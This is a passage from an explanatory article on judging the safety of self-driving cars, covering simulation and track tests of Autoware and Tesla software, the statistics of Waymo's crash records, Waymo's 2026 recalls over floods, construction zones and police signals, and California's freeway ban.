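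The program received the true positions of all other road users, so this rate excludes perception errors and would probably be worse with real sensors. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, but this is weak evidence of realism because Liu and colleagues adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics. A twofold error in the traffic model would matter a great deal when judging a car near the human level, but hardly at all for a program 1,000 times worse than people.

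The competency test also assumes that a vehicle that passes one case would pass similar cases nearby, which the other test casts doubt on. This assumption is how 36 cut-ins can certify a competency at 95% confidence, whereas 36 independent random trials would show only that the failure probability is below 8%. In the traffic simulation, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another vehicle was in one particular relative position, so passing a nearby case would not have revealed the fault. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

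On the physical track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases it faced, five in each of two situations. Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and ten passes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A real car running Autoware also drove among virtual traffic and crashed several times. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), already described the Autoware experiment, so the experiment provides little evidence about newer software. Liu and colleagues have shown that the assessment can reject a poor driving program and find useful bugs, but not yet that it can measure a good program.

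### What the crash records show

Once a system is in service, near misses can change a decision sooner than collisions. In 10,000 approaches, the braking car would average 0.09 collisions if the standard deviation of its detection distance is 5 metres and 1.8 if it is 6. It would detect the obstacle from less than 45 metres away about 13 times in the first case and 62 times in the second. Before release, an approver could decide to impose the lower speed limit if more than 30 such detections occur in 10,000 approaches.

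Published records of robotaxis mostly count crashes. Engadget reports two comparisons with human drivers, and Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds the newspaper's own analysis of federal data:

| Comparison | Result | Who did the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All Waymo crashes in 2025, against human drivers | About 65% fewer | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund |
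| Waymo crashes with serious injuries, against human drivers | 94% fewer | Waymo |
| Waymo crashes per million miles, over time | Falling | Los Angeles Times |

The first two results don't conflict, because they cover different crashes. The institute's result is more independent, but Engadget gives neither the mileage nor the human baseline behind either figure. There are also few serious crashes. If human drivers would have had 50 over the same distance, a 94% reduction would leave three, and a fourth would make the reduction 92%.

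Deaths are even rarer. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about two deaths in the nearly 200 million miles that Waymo had reported by early 2026. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, that distance would be too short to show that they are less deadly than human drivers.

The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per mile fell. The rate is the better measure of the software, but residents are affected by the total number of crashes. Waymo's results don't apply to other companies. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin.

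### The recalls of 2026

Waymo's record also includes failures that barely show up in crash statistics. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. It had perceived the hazard but responded wrongly. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were an interim remedy, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final one.

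Failures in construction zones proved harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

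The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents describe eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the last three came after Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions on 6 November to prevent such cases. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, with a halt to freeway driving as the interim remedy. Rivers says the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet.

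A second recall filed that day concerned police hand signals. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The software hadn't kept the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight. In a Markov decision process, the state has to include the officer's last signal. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

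### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and cited two incidents: on 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway service in other states, but its cars continued to drive on California's surface streets.

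If Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on freeways, the restriction could cause more crashes than it prevents by sending passengers back to human drivers. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, doubts that the attempt to pass the police would have ended badly, because the cars are good at avoiding collisions, but still supports the pause. The department had stronger grounds than one odd incident, because similar events had happened in May, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November ones followed both an earlier restriction and corrective action. If the department had waited for a collision before acting, a car might have hit someone at freeway speed.

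A system can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious hazard of this kind. Suppose human drivers crash 3 times per million miles and a robotaxi crashes once per million on ordinary roads. If one mile in 10,000 is in a closed lane, where it crashes 1,000 times per million miles, its overall rate is 1.1 per million, still 63% below the human rate. For someone working in that lane, each robotaxi mile is 1,000 times as dangerous as a mile on an ordinary road. The cars also share software, so one fault can send seven of them into construction lanes on the same day.

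Waymo had foreseen these conditions. When its freeway service opened in November 2025, engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that construction and law enforcement could be different on freeways, according to Baron. The developer therefore has to measure how the car behaves in a condition, not just name it in advance.

To lift the restriction, Waymo must show the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Total mileage is a poor measure of that. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an error. These could take place on the road with a specialist at the wheel, on a track, or in a simulator that Waymo has checked against both. The encounters would have to involve different closures, because 3,000 passes of the same row of cones mostly test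 the same decision.
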